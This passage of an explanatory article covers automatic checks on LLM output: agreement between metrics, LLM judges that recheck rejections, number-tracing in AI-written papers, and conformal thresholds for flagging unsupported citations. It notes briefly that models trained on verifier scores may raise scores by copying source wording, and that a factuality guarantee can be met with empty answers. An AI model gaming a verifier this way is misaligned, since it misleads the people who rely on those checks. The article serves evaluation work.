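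Keeping only the pairs on which both metrics agree removes many mistakes if the metrics' errors are independent. If each metric picks the better summary 70% of the time, both are right for 49% of pairs and both are wrong for 9%, so about 84% of the pairs kept have the right label. But requiring agreement can't remove a shared bias. Both metrics may score text higher when it resembles the source, so a paraphrase that loses on one is likely to lose on the other.

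The two summaries are worded similarly, so neither can be much more extractive than the other, which should limit this problem. But the similarity also makes them harder to tell apart with automatic metrics. Ye and colleagues used another such metric, AlignScore, to score the two most probable summaries from different models, and the average scores never differed by more than 1.4 points out of 100.

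Training improved factuality scores for models ranging from BART, which has about 400 million parameters, to a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Smaller models scored about as well as larger ones, and the researchers saw no model lose its earlier abilities through training. This is good evidence that imperfect verifiers can provide a useful training signal if their scores are handled carefully.

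The study by Ye and colleagues is weaker evidence about copying. It measured factuality with AlignScore and FactCC, and coherence with ROUGE-L and BARTScore. None of these metrics directly shows whether the summaries copied more from their sources, and the factuality metrics could reward copying. A developer who trains on entailment scores should track how many of a summary's word pairs also appear in the source, and have people judge samples from before and after training. If factuality scores and copying rise together, some of the apparent improvement may come from wording that the verifier is more likely to accept.

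### Checking the rejections again

When every claim matters, a user can first run a verifier that needs little compute, then have an LLM or a person check only the claims it rejects. In the batch of 1,000 claims, the second check would cover 176. Suppose an LLM judge does this check, accepting 90% of supported claims and rejecting 90% of unsupported ones, with errors unrelated to the first verifier's. It would restore about 130 of the 144 supported claims and wrongly accept about three of the 32 unsupported ones. About two thirds of the remaining 43 rejections would be correct, up from 18% after the first check.

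The gain is much smaller if the two verifiers make similar mistakes. In the study of cardiology answers by Masimov and colleagues, the second LLM repeated 48% of the first one's false rejections and missed 18% of the real errors. At those rates, the judge would leave about 95 rejections in this batch, and only about 26 would be right. In either case, the second check can't find the eight unsupported claims that the first verifier accepted.

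Alfaqeeh and colleagues report how two very different checkers work together. The first is a program for tracing numbers in AI-written papers. It certifies a number only if the words around it match the labels in a result file well enough and slightly altered numbers match less well. The second is an LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, which received the relevant part of the paper and the three best-matching file entries. Neither checker had been tuned on the 129 numbers in the comparison, of which human annotators could trace 94.

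Their published totals imply the following results.

| Program | LLM | Numbers | Traceable according to annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | Accepted | 52 | 51 (98%) |
| Certified | Rejected | 5 | 0 |
| Not certified | Accepted | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Not certified | Rejected | 22 | 3 (14%) |

The program certified 51 of the 94 traceable numbers (54%), and the LLM accepted 91 (97%). The LLM was weak on numbers that were in the files but described something else, such as one run's result that the paper presented as an average of several. In the full sample of 211 numbers, the LLM accepted 19 of the 53 that annotators couldn't trace (36%), while the program certified seven (13%). An LLM that checks claims against abstracts could similarly accept a claim that reports the placebo group's relapse rate as the treatment group's.

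You can use the table to compare ways of combining the two methods. In the last two rows of the next table, we assume that a person makes no mistakes.

| Method | Numbers a person reads | Untraceable numbers accepted | Traceable numbers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 0 | 6 | 43 |
| LLM alone | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Accept if either method accepts | 0 | 16 | 3 |
| Person reads everything the program didn't certify | 72 | 6 | 0 |
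| Person reads everything unless both methods accept | 77 | 1 | 0 |

Letting the LLM overrule the program's rejections saves 40 traceable numbers but accepts 10 more untraceable ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore recommend using the LLM to sort the uncertified numbers for human review, but not to make the final decision. Their data suggest that running the LLM on the certified numbers is also worthwhile. In this sample, a person reading five more numbers would have caught five of the program's six errors.

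The savings would be smaller in a real paper, because the researchers deliberately included many numbers that the program had certified. After correcting for this, they estimate that the program certifies about 23% of all numbers, so a person would have to read at least three quarters of them. The LLM also depends on the program to find the right file entries.

Some rejected claims need a different source, because an LLM summarising several abstracts may write a supported claim but cite the wrong abstract. Goo and colleagues built a tool that looks for a better passage before it flags a citation. It ranks the other passages by simple word matching, and the verifier then checks the top one, because word matching can't distinguish support from contradiction. On 1,375 questions about research papers, word matching ranked the right passage first 69% of the time, compared with 76% for the best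 LLM. In the LLMs' answers, however, most of the claims that deserved flagging had no support in any of the passages.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Goo and colleagues also set a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. Their method, split conformal prediction, limits how many unsupported citations get past the verifier. It uses only the order of the scores, so a verifier whose usual threshold is much too strict can still work well. The steps are:

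1. Collect citations that people have labelled as unsupported. Suppose there are 25.
2. Have the verifier score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a tolerance α, the share of unsupported citations that may get through. For a tolerance of 10%, α is 0.1.
4. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), where n is the number of scores, and round up. Here, 26 × 0.9 = 23.4, so k = 24.
5. Use the 24th lowest score as the threshold, and flag every new citation that scores at or below it.

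The guarantee holds because the score of a new unsupported citation from the same population as the first 25 is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the combined order. The chance that it falls at or below the 24th score is therefore at least 24/26, or 92.3%. In 1,000 random trials with 25 scores each, the method caught 92.2% of unsupported citations on average, while using the 90th percentile of the 25 scores caught only 84.8%. With 200 scores, the two methods gave almost the same result.

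The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of 25 citations, but the user has only one set. If no scores are tied, about 27% of such sets produce a threshold that catches less than 90% of unsupported citations. A larger set makes a serious shortfall less likely. With a 10% tolerance, the set needs at least nine scores. With fewer, k is larger than n and the only safe rule is to flag everything.

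The method doesn't limit how many supported citations are flagged, so a rule that flagged all of them would still satisfy its guarantee. The method is practical because it flags few citations. Goo and colleagues first calibrated the threshold on questions paired with irrelevant passages from the same paper. At a 90% target, it flagged 2.5% of the citations in answers written with a plain prompt, 3.3% with OpenScholar's method and 6.1% with PaperQA2's.

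Those low figures came from easy examples: irrelevant passages, which the verifier gave an average score of 0.20. SciFact's refuted claims were harder to catch. They averaged 0.50, so many scored above the same threshold, which caught only 37% of them. Raising the target to 98% caught 61%.

Recalibrating on the harder claims brought the catch rate back to 90%, but the verifier then flagged about 46% of the citations in the LLMs' answers. Goo and colleagues consider the refuted claims close to the hardest case, so the real catch rate and share of citations flagged probably lie between the two results. Still, the verifier is of little benefit to a reviewer who has to read nearly half of all citations.

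One recommendation is to label at least 200 of the system's flagged citations and recalibrate on the unsupported ones. But every flagged citation scored at or below the old threshold, so a new threshold based only on those scores can never be higher than the old one, even if many unsupported citations scored above it. A random sample of all citations avoids this but takes far more reading. If 4% of citations are unsupported, finding 25 of them takes about 625 labels.

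Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found similar weaknesses in a method with a stronger guarantee. The method removes low-scoring claims from an LLM's answer so that, with a chosen probability, every remaining claim is factual. For each answer in the calibration set, it finds the lowest threshold that would remove all the false claims. It then sets one threshold high enough for most of these answers, with the same kind of correction for small samples.

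The researchers tested this on short biographies, mathematics problems and questions from search engines. NLI models did well as scorers. On the biographies, a DeBERTa model that compared each claim with the whole reference text matched or beat LLMs that rated their confidence in the claim. The researchers estimated that it needed about a thirtieth of the computation of a single run of gpt-oss-20b, one of the LLMs they tested.

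The guarantee often failed when the calibration claims came from a different LLM, with the share of fully factual answers falling below the target, especially for high targets and on the mathematics problems. The share also fell sharply when the researchers replaced 10% to 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought the share back up to the target, but only by making the threshold so strict that many more answers lost all their claims. The method counts an empty answer as factual, so a system can meet its target by returning empty answers.
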